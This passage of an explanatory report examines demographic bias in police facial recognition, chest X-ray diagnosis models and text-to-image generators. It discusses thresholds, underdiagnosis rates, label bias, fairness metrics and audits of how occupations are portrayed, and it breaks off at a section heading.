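The test was easier than police work in two ways. Its photographs were sharp and generally well posed, unlike many CCTV stills, and its database was about a hundredth of the size of the real one. Under the simple model, a database 100 times larger gives 100 times as many false candidates at the same threshold, if its make-up stays the same.

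Real police searches differ from the test in both the make-up of the database and the people searched for. The laboratory estimated whose faces would wrongly come top at a threshold of 0.70 if the probe images had the same demographic mix as police arrests. Black women made up 9% of these false top candidates, compared with 1% of the people arrested. Asian men made up 27% of the false candidates, compared with 7% of arrests, and white men 29%, compared with 69%. The estimate still uses the balanced test database, so the real shares are probably different. The laboratory also says that the choice of people to search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does.

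### The dispute over the setting

Officials had known of some of these differences for years. The journalists Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men. The laboratory gave the Home Office its first findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a ministerial answer to Parliament by Jones (2026).

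Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches returning possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. In documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but described a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

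The fall from 56% to 14% is poor evidence of that impact, because these are the shares of searches that returned any candidates, even if all of them were wrong. The laboratory's results suggest that with good photographs, a stricter threshold removes mostly wrong candidates. In its tests, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lowered the FPIR by 33 percentage points and the TPIR by 8. The loss of correct matches could be much larger with blurred CCTV stills, which give lower scores even for the right person. To measure the impact, the council would need to count how many of the lost leads had pointed to the right person.

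The Home Office and the council refused to disclose the threshold in use, but the Home Office said that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. In the laboratory's table, this rate (the TPIR) reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below. If the statement refers to those results, police are probably using a setting at which roughly 10% or more of searches for Black women who are not in the database return a false match. This is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's description of the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

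More recent figures also suggest that police have not returned to the stricter setting. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a seller of face-comparison software, cites the police inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That is above 56% and far above 14%, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same searches.

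### Human review

The main defence of the system is that people make the decisions. The Home Office says that police treat results as intelligence rather than evidence and always look for corroboration, and that a trained operator and an investigator both check each match. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

Critics, including Charlie Whelton of the campaign group Liberty in the Morning Star, replied that nobody knew how many people police had questioned because of a false match. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

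Officials had also kept the findings from outside regulators. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police (ICO, *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee local forces, objected that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards (APCC, 2025).

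Careful review does not remove a disparity between groups if it works equally well for all of them. Suppose police run 10,000 searches for Black women and 10,000 for white women, none of whom are in the database, and the software returns a false candidate in 990 of the searches for Black women and 10 of those for white women. If reviewers wrongly accept a candidate in 5% of the searches that return one, police will pursue about 50 mistaken leads per 10,000 searches for Black women and 0.5 per 10,000 for white women. Review has prevented most of the mistaken leads, but the ratio is still 99 to 1. Reviewers also see the faces that the software found most similar among 19 million, so a wrong candidate may look convincing.

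The laboratory did not test the reviewers, so the government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, the police inspectorate, to examine whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate had already urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" the technology and to run a search before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

In November 2026 the inspectorate reported that the safeguards were not working reliably. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, says inspectors found that some investigators did not know that results were intelligence rather than evidence. Some did too little to corroborate a match before acting, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Users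 also uploaded blurred probe images and pictures with several faces. CaraComp adds that police did not always record their use of the system, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why.

These findings weaken the defence but do not show how often it fails. The inspectorate says the most serious cases are few, and the coverage gives no figure for the number of people police wrongly questioned or arrested. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the police chiefs, responded that policing remained committed to "ethical, proportionate and responsible use".

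Deployment mismatch has stronger evidence here than any other source of unfairness. The inspectors documented unsuitable photographs and officers who treated a lead as proof, and both depart from the use that the Home Office describes. Underrepresentation in Cognitec's training data is a plausible but untested explanation for why Black and Asian strangers scored higher, because the laboratory did not examine that data.

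### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office's other response is to replace the software. Cognitec says the police version, 5.5, is out of date. Its marketing manager told Biometric Update, in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that later upgrades had significantly reduced bias. The government has instead chosen an algorithm from IDEMIA for a new national service. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that algorithm's test, the National Physical Laboratory found settings at which it is highly accurate and shows no significant variation between groups.

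That result is promising, but Cognitec's software also had settings with no significant variation in false positives, and police chose not to keep the higher threshold. The Home Office says it will base the recommended settings on the test evidence, and that police can consider changing them later "as a matter of operational policy". This arrangement would not prevent a repeat of the 2024 reversal.

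The Home Office planned to begin operational testing of the new algorithm in early 2026 and expected to bring it into use that year. But the inspectorate's November report still describes an algorithm that is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so the replacement was apparently not yet in use at the time of the inspection. Also in November, the government announced a statutory framework for police face recognition. The framework, set out in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), would include an independent body with powers to enforce standards, which could in principle give someone outside the police a say over the threshold.

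### Which metric fits a police search

NIST considers accuracy by rank, with no threshold, appropriate for police investigations in which people review the candidates. This measures how often the right person comes first, which is useful for a detective to know. Cognitec's software scored 99.91% on this measure, with almost no difference between groups. But the measure covers only searches for people who are in the database, and leaves out searches for anyone else, in which every candidate is the wrong person.

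The false positive identification rate (FPIR) covers searches for people who are not in the database, and it suits systems that apply a threshold. Evaluators should report it for each combination of race and sex, and measure it at the threshold police use, with photographs of the quality police have and a database like the real one. They should also report the true positive identification rate (TPIR) for the same groups, because a threshold that protects innocent people may also leave more crimes unsolved for victims in some groups.

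If a system has no threshold, every search returns someone and the FPIR is 100% for all groups. Comparing the number of false candidates from each group, which the laboratory also measured, is then more useful. Neither the FPIR nor this count measures how often officers act on a wrong match. Forces could calculate that rate for each group if they recorded every search, the reviewers' decision and what happened to the person identified.

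## Chest X-ray models: missed illness and the move to new hospitals

A chest X-ray classifier scores an image for about a dozen findings, such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Many classifiers also have a "no finding" label for images that show none of these. A hospital could use such a model for triage, to decide whose X-ray a doctor should look at first.

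In triage, labelling an ill patient "no finding" is a more serious error than giving the wrong disease label. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this error **underdiagnosis**. A patient with the wrong disease label still sees a doctor, who can correct the mistake from symptoms and other tests, but a patient wrongly labelled healthy gets low priority and may wait too long for treatment. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients whom the model labels healthy. This is the false negative rate for illness, although papers often call it the false positive rate for "no finding".

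Overall accuracy can hide a large gap in underdiagnosis. Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients from each of two groups, and 200 in each group are ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed | 20 | 60 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| Ill patients among those labelled healthy | 2.7% | 7.3% |

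The model misses three times as many ill patients in group B, but it also raises fewer false alarms there, so its accuracy is the same for both groups.

An overall false negative rate can hide a gap as well. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial product that found 84% of cases on average in published tests. Women made up 47% of the patients. If all the missed cases were in women, the product would have found only 1 − 0.16 / 0.47, or 66%, of the cases among women. This is a hypothetical worst case, but published studies rarely rule it out. Of 545 studies validating commercial radiology products, only 77 gave both the number of patients and the results for groups by sex, age or race, and eight did so for race.

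### Underdiagnosis in three public datasets

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used three collections of chest X-rays, with 707,626 images in total: MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained the same kind of neural network classifier on each collection and on all three combined, and used one threshold for all patients.

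Only the Boston data included race and insurance. In that data, underdiagnosis was more common among women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

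Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in the Stanford data and the combined data. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. The NIH hospital is unusual in admitting only people with illnesses its researchers are studying, and the NIH test set included few patients over 80.

Like group B in the example, the groups with more underdiagnosis usually had fewer healthy people wrongly labelled ill. If the models had simply been less accurate for these groups, they would have made more errors of both kinds. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models were selectively labelling patients in these groups healthy.

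Another reasonable metric gives the opposite result. When the researchers measured how often a "no finding" was wrong, women and younger patients did better than men and older patients. Younger patients did better because a smaller share of them are ill. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young patients and 600 of 1,000 old patients are ill, and the model misses 30% of the ill young patients (60) and 15% of the ill old ones (90). If it correctly clears 720 healthy young patients and 280 healthy old ones, a "no finding" is wrong 8% of the time for the young and 24% for the old. A hospital that checked only this figure would think the model served young patients better, although it misses ill young patients at twice the rate of ill old ones.

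Underrepresentation is not a convincing explanation for the gap between the sexes, since women supplied 48% of the Boston images.

### Biased labels or a shared threshold?

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that differences in the data could produce such gaps even if the model had learned the signs of disease equally well for everyone. Groups differ in age and in how often they are ill. In the Stanford data, 7% of white women over 40 are labelled "no finding", compared with 15% of those under 40. For Black women, the figures are 9% and 21%. If the model uses one threshold for everyone, such differences can raise a group's underdiagnosis rate while lowering its false alarms. Developers can correct this by reweighting the data or adjusting the threshold.

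Label bias is harder to correct. If doctors overlook illness more often in Black patients, a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same. Bernhardt and colleagues think relabeling the images is the best remedy, and perhaps the only one.

The 2021 study split each dataset at random, so any such bias was also in the test labels. Suppose the test set includes 50 ill Black patients wrongly labelled "no finding". A model that detects their illness is scored as making 50 errors, while a model that repeats the doctors' mistakes is scored as making none. The test could therefore show a gap between groups for the fair model and none for the unfair one.

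The labels were noisy too. Software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and its "no finding" labels scored only 0.76 out of 1 against radiologists' own labels, on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had acknowledged that the records might contain doctors' biases and that the software might work less well for some groups. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) objected in a second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, that researchers must account for other differences between the groups before blaming the algorithm.

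Two checks would help separate these explanations. If a gap disappears when experts relabel the test images, the old labels were responsible. Researchers can also compare the model's AUROC across groups. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. If the AUROC is equal across groups but the error rates differ, one group's scores are shifted relative to the threshold. If the AUROC is lower in one group, the model is worse at distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones in that group.

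*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 117 chest X-ray models, covering 13 findings and nine image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers). Within the Boston and Stanford hospitals, no model's AUROC differed significantly between races, but false positive rates did in 107 models in Boston and 54 in Stanford. In Boston, the median difference was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.

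Groups with fewer false alarms often had more missed illness. Among Boston patients under 40 without the finding, the median model wrongly flagged 13% of Hispanic patients and 28% of white patients. Among those with the finding, it detected it in 50% of Hispanic patients and 70% of white patients. This resembles the 2021 pattern and suggests that using the same threshold for every group explains much of it.

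Within each hospital, no single model showed a significant racial difference in sensitivity (the share of cases found), so the evidence for a racial gap in missed illness comes from the pattern across models. In Boston, the study could have failed to detect AUROC differences smaller than about 0.08. Because the study used labels from the same public datasets, equal AUROCs do not rule out label bias.

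Balancing the encoders' training data by race did not reduce the racial difference in false positive rates in this study. The median difference was 9.6 percentage points for encoders trained on equal numbers of images from each racial group, and 8.9 for encoders trained on the original mix. This is evidence against underrepresentation as the cause of the difference, but it is not conclusive, because the final classifier on top of each encoder was still trained on unbalanced data.

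For age, however, Lotfinia and colleagues found significant AUROC differences between groups within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models, so adjusting the threshold would not be enough to serve all ages equally well.

The researchers also identified two ways an audit can find a gap that isn't there. One is to pool patients from different hospitals. When they pooled patients from all the hospitals, 40 models had significant racial differences in AUROC, although none did within either hospital that recorded race. All the Hispanic patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. The other is to treat several X-rays of one patient as independent evidence. When the researchers assigned race to patients at random, a test that did this still found a "significant" gap in false positive rates 52% of the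 time.

### Demographic shortcuts

Neural networks can infer a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists can barely do. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience, to identify patients' sex, age and race from 480 X-rays. The radiologists identified sex fairly well, age much less well, and race only slightly better than chance. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the internal features of CheXzero, a model trained to match X-rays to radiologists' reports. The classifier's AUROC was 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for Black patients.

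A **demographic shortcut** is the use of demographic information, such as age, in place of signs of disease. If most young patients in the training data are healthy, a model can reduce its errors by favouring "no finding" whenever the bones look young. This gives the right result for most young patients, but it makes the model more likely to miss those who are ill.

A model may encode a patient's age without using it in a diagnosis. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether encoding goes together with unfairness by comparing many disease models trained on the Boston data. The more accurately a classifier could predict a patient's demographic group from a model's features, the larger that model's gaps in underdiagnosis between groups tended to be. For models predicting "no finding", the correlation was 0.82 for age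 and 0.81 for race and sex combined.

Correlation alone would be weak evidence of shortcuts, but the researchers also tried to remove them. One method trains a second network to guess the patient's group from the disease model's features, while training the disease model to make that guess fail. In standard models for cardiomegaly, false negative rates differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Training this way closed the gap with a similar overall AUROC. Another method, which concentrates training on the worst-served group, did the same, so the first method's success does not prove that shortcuts caused the whole gap.

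Removing demographic information can make a model worse. Sex affects breast cancer risk, for example, so a model that ignored it would be worse at predicting that risk.

### Moving to another hospital

Closing a gap in one hospital does not ensure that it stays closed in another. In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested this with 3,456 models trained on the Boston data, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes, six training methods, twelve settings and three random starts. They then tested the models on five other datasets: one from Stanford, two from Bethesda in the US, one from Spain and one from Vietnam.

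Models with a high AUROC in Boston tended to have a high one elsewhere, but fairness often did not transfer. The correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98 for pleural effusion and age. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had only a weak positive one.

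Moving a model to a new hospital can harm one group more than another and open a gap between them. In one test, a "no finding" model trained at Stanford had nearly the same underdiagnosis rate for women and men. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of about 3 points. A fairness test at Stanford would not have revealed this problem, which is called deployment mismatch.

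A hospital buying a model usually has no results from its own patients yet. It can still take the models with nearly the best overall AUROC and choose the one whose features reveal least about the patient's group. Yang and colleagues found that, over 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, this led to smaller gaps on average at new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap where it was developed. A plausible reason is that the link between, say, age and illness varies between hospitals, so a model that relies on it will make different errors in each.

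The rule lowers the average gap but doesn't guarantee a small one at any particular hospital, so hospitals still need to test models locally. Overall performance can also fall when a model moves to a new hospital. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports losses of up to 24% in specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears. Yet the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI models, according to the 2024 study.

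### Vision-language models and radiologists

Newer medical models learn from images and text together, and can answer questions about an X-ray or write a report. CheXzero learned from X-rays and their reports without disease labels, which could in theory spare it some of the labelling bias. The 2025 study by Yang and colleagues compared it with three board-certified radiologists on 666 Stanford X-rays with reference labels from radiologists. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with AUROCs of 0.917 to 0.938 on three findings. But its underdiagnosis rates differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did, especially between white men and Black women.

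This answers part of the objection to the 2021 study because radiologists, not software, produced the labels. The size of the gap is still uncertain. Some groups among the 666 images are small, and p-values as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶ look implausible for a test of this size. They probably come from treating 1,000 resamples of the same images as separate evidence.

On 39,053 X-rays from Spain that physicians had labelled, the gap between women and men exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48. The largest gap by age, 100 points, was for tracheostomy tubes, which are devices rather than illnesses, and was based on only 163 images.

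Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five models 6,048 yes-or-no questions about X-rays, with the same mix of findings and healthy cases for each sex and age band. They found no significant difference by sex or age, though they could not reliably detect gaps below about 5 points. The result supports the argument that case mix can create apparent unfairness, but the study did not test CheXzero, and its images came from the unusual NIH collection.

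The same test exposed a failure that comparing groups would miss. Two models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of the 432 cases of pneumothorax and explained their wrong answers in fluent medical language. Their overall accuracy was barely above chance, so a careful buyer might have rejected them anyway. MedGemma had the best overall accuracy, at 70%, but detected only 38% of the pneumothoraces.

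*DUCX* (Xu, Jin and Li, 2026) tested systems in which a language model can call on other tools, such as a classifier, before answering multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. In one system, accuracy differed by only 2.1 percentage points between patients under 60 and older patients, but the gap in equalized odds was 20.8 points, a rough estimate with an interval from 9 to 34 points. The questions had six possible answers, so this gap is not a rate of missed illness.

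The text a user supplies can also introduce unfairness. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can pick up different disease rates for different groups from example X-rays and diagnoses in its prompt. *Hearsay* (2026) reports that vision-language models produce diagnoses even when they receive no image, and that these diagnoses vary with the patient's demographic description.

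### Calibration and levelling down

A model can be well calibrated, so that a given score means the same risk in every group, and still miss many ill patients. In the example at the start of this section, 20% of the patients in group B are ill. If the model gave every patient in group B a score of 20%, it would be perfectly calibrated for the group, but with a threshold of 50% it would miss every ill patient in it.

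Conversely, a hospital could equalise the false negative rates by setting a separate threshold for each group, even if a score of 30% meant a 30% risk in group A and a 50% risk in group B. A doctor who read the scores as probabilities would then undertreat group B. Evaluators therefore need to measure both false negative rates and calibration. In the 2024 study, the "no finding" models with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis tended to have larger gaps in calibration error, with a correlation of −0.85 for age.

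Some ways of equalising false negative rates are better than others. In the example, the model misses 10% of ill patients in group A and 30% in group B. Lowering the threshold for group B until its rate is also 10% would find 40 more ill patients, but would also cause more false alarms. Raising the threshold for group A until its rate is 30% would close the gap too, but the model would miss 40 more ill patients in group A and find no more in group B. Researchers call this second approach **levelling down**.

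Levelling down can happen unintentionally. If no pair of thresholds gives two groups equal and acceptable false positive and false negative rates, a developer can make the rates exactly equal only by adding random errors to the model's predictions for the better-served group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that this is ethical in medicine, where some groups are harder to diagnose than others.

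Separate thresholds are also hard to use in practice, because the hospital must know each patient's group, people do not always report their race consistently, and small groups such as elderly Hispanic women may have too few cases to set a threshold reliably. One alternative is to set thresholds by the direction from which the X-ray was taken, which does not require knowing the patient's race. Lotter reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis this way, according to Lotfinia and colleagues.

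A poor model can do well on metrics that report only the gap between groups. *FairLLaVA*, a 2026 study of models that write X-ray reports, found that Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest gaps by race and age on a measure of report quality, but its overall score was 16.1, compared with 34.3 for the best model. The pneumothorax results are more extreme, because a model that misses every case has a false negative rate of 100% in every group and therefore no gap.

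## Image generators: how occupations and identities are portrayed

A user who asks for "a pilot" doesn't specify the pilot's sex, age or skin colour, but the picture has to show them, so auditors have no correct answer to compare it with. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, point out that a generator must fill in such missing details from the norms in its training data.

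Text-to-image models learn from captioned pictures that developers collect from the web. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, learned from LAION-5B, a dataset that includes 2.3 billion pictures with English captions. During training, the developers add noise to each picture and the model learns to remove it, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt.

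*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) describes two main points where associations enter an image generator. The first is the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. It is often trained on web data and may already link "doctor" with men. The second is the image network, which tends to produce whatever most often appeared with similar captions in its training data.

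Auditors measure **representation shares** instead of error rates. They generate many images from one prompt, record which group each person appears to belong to, and compare each group's share with a reference, such as an equal split.

### The first large audits

Bianchi and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by one of ten occupations, and generated 100 images for each. They found only women among the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants, although women were a slight majority of US flight attendants. They classified 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% in the US workforce. Rewording the prompt did not always help, as most images of "a white poor person" still showed darker skin.

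In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) studied images of 146 professions from three systems, using 210 images per profession from each system. They ranked the professions by the share of women in the US workforce and divided them into fifths. For each fifth, the table compares women's share of the workforce with the share of images that resembled pictures generated from prompts containing the word "woman".

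| Professions | Women in US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fifth with most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

For occupations held mostly by women or mostly by men, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated images with a gender split close to the actual workforce's. It differed from the workforce mainly in professions with a more even mix, so an audit limited to nurses and mechanics would have missed most of the difference.

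The two studies' findings on OpenAI's DALL·E 2 differ. Bianchi and colleagues saw a range of skin tones and both sexes in its pictures of occupations, which they credited to OpenAI's safeguards, while Luccioni and colleagues found it the least diverse of the three systems they tested. Luccioni and colleagues used the model through a programming interface and could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts or whether the model stayed the same from day to day.

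### Audits of newer models

Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested commercial generators with 75 prompts and obtained 965 images.

| Professions | Men in US workforce | Men in generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Not stereotyped | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Contreras concludes that the models amplify stereotypes, and writes that they showed a smaller share of men in stereotypically female professions than the workforce has. But on average, the images showed slightly more men in those professions too, though the difference is not statistically significant. The pattern looks more like a general skew towards men than an exaggeration of stereotypes in both directions. The study also reports a correlation of 0.87 between the shares of men in the workforce and in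 the images, but a correlation cannot detect such a skew, because it stays the same if the share of men rises by 15 percentage points in every profession.

A nearly even overall split between men and women can also hide stereotyping. Runway's Gen-4 showed 46.7% men across all prompts, but it drew men in 96% of the images for stereotypically male professions and 4% for stereotypically female ones. Amazon's Nova Canvas had a similar overall share, 48.6%, with much less stereotyping (64% and 37.5%). The percentages for male and female professions are rough because each is based on about 25 images.

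Pooling results from different models hides large differences between them. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) analysed 3,200 images from prompts such as "a person" and "someone". Women made up 61.5% of the total, but 93.7% for Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and 29.4% for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Results also depended on the prompt's wording. GPT Image drew men 99% of the time for "a human being" but 27.5% of the time for "someone". For both models, software classified the people shown as white in about 96% of images.

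Newer versions of an image generator are not reliably more gender-balanced. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. The share of men was 77% in version 1.5, rose to 81% in SDXL and fell to 70% in version 3 Medium. But in both the oldest and the newest version, occupations were on average about 29 percentage points away from an equal split. The newest version drew more teachers and social workers as women, but it drew 98% of pilots as men, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney showed a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations, mostly ones in which women are the majority of US workers.

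### One occupation, three references

How biased a generator appears can depend heavily on the reference used, as the example of pilots shows. Women are 9% of US pilots in the labour statistics that Gupta and Brown use. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) report that women are 30.4% of the people in a sample of LAION images whose captions mention a pilot. They also generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 for each of four prompts. The last three columns give the difference from each reference in percentage points.

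| Prompt | Women generated | Equal split (50%) | US workforce (9%) | Training images (30.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of the face of a pilot" | 34.7% | −15.3 | +25.7 | +4.3 |
| "A portrait photo of a pilot" | 12.2% | −37.8 | +3.2 | −18.2 |
| "A photo of a pilot smiling" | 66.3% | +16.3 | +57.3 | +35.9 |
| "A photo of a pilot at work" | 15.9% | −34.1 | +6.9 | −14.5 |

With the first prompt, the share of women in the model's images is below the 50% of an equal split, nearly four times their share of the workforce, and close to their share of the training images, since the 4.3-point difference is within sampling error. With the second prompt, the share of women nearly matches the workforce but is far below that in the training images.

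A generator's images can be compared with its training images, the actual workforce or an equal split, and each comparison has a different use. Comparing them with the training images helps to explain where a skew came from, but doesn't make it acceptable. The workforce is a sensible reference for pictures meant to show an occupation as it is, although the figure depends on the country and the year. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) grouped occupations using Finnish statistics. By that standard DALL·E 3 failed badly, with women in only 3% of its images of gender-balanced occupations, compared with 48% for Ideogram. An equal split suits pictures meant to suggest who could do a job, such as illustrations for a careers leaflet.

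An auditor who samples many images can see that a generator matches the workforce, but a user who sees only a few may not. If women made up 9% of the pilots a generator drew and it made each picture independently, a user who asked for four pictures would see no women 69% of the time (0.91⁴). Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common a group is.

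Few audits set a pass mark, according to Smith and colleagues. One they cite, by Naik and Nushi, used a band of 5% around the US workforce figure, and only 8 of 43 occupations fell within it. Even a pass would not show how people see the images, since Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, found only a partial correlation between standard bias metrics and users' ratings for five generators.

When Bianchi and colleagues asked DALL·E for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the visibly disabled person in the image appeared to be listening to someone else. An audit that only checked whether the image showed a disabled woman would have rated it a success.

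### Labelling people who do not exist

People in generated images have no actual sex or race, so labels only record how they look to a viewer or a classifier, usually with just two options for gender. Luccioni and colleagues therefore avoided labelling individual images. They generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, sorted them into 24 clusters by visual similarity, and checked which clusters the pictures of each profession fell into.

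Race labels for generated faces are more reliable for some groups than for others. In a small study in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), people guessed the race of generated faces without seeing the prompts. They could reliably identify faces that the prompts had described as Asian, Black or white, but not those from three other groups, which the researchers merged into "Others". If an audit publishes precise shares for such groups, those figures are probably noise.

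Classifiers for sex are more accurate. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, and one of the two researchers agreed with its labels on 48 of 50 images. That is accurate enough to show a large majority of men, but not to measure a small minority of women. If DeepFace mislabels 4% of men, a set of images containing only men will appear to be 4% women. Their finding that 97–100% of generated programmers were men could therefore mean that none were women.

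Measuring skin colour directly avoids racial categories, but lighting and make-up can affect the measurements. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* found darker average skin in Gemini's pictures than in GPT Image's, a difference that the shared label "white" had hidden. But Gemini's pictures mostly showed women, often with blush on their cheeks, and the researcher thinks this may explain part of the difference.

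### Do models exaggerate their training data?

Researchers often say that image generators amplify the bias in their data. Seshadri and colleagues tested this for 62 occupations. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, then

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

For pilots, the difference with the "portrait" prompt is 37.8 − 19.6, or 18.2 points. The average across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which seems to confirm the claim.

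However, the training captions differed from the prompts. People who write captions tend to mention sex when it is unexpected, and the captions stated it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Women were 17.6% of all mechanics in the sample, but only about 9% of those whose captions didn't state a sex (0.32 × 17.6 against 0.70 × 82.4). The prompt "a photo of a mechanic" resembles those captions, so 9% is the fairer comparison.

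| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not state a sex | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure overstates amplification because many of those captions specified which sex to draw. Amplification was 2.05 points for captions that did not. With both restrictions, two of the four prompts still showed significant amplification. The measure also leaves out occupations whose skew changes direction, such as surgeons, who were 30% women in the training images but 83% women in the images from the "face" prompt.

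Even so, most of the apparent amplification came from how the training and generated images were compared, and later work does not always take this into account. Smith and colleagues cite the study as an example of amplification because the share of women among engineers fell from 25% in the training images to 10% in the generated ones. Seshadri and colleagues use those numbers to argue the opposite, because women were also about 10% of the engineers in training images whose captions did not state a sex.

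These results are good evidence for corpus bias, because the model largely reproduced the associations in its captioned training images. The rest of the gap is closer to deployment mismatch, because users write short, vague prompts unlike the captions the model learned from. Whatever the cause, users see the more skewed pictures. The study covers only two early versions of Stable Diffusion, and most commercial developers do not publish their training data. The opposite defaults of Gemini and GPT Image suggest that developers' choices now matter too. Those choices can also increase bias. According to Luccioni and colleagues, OpenAI found that this happened when it filtered explicit images out of DALL·E 2's training data.

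### Gemini in February 2024

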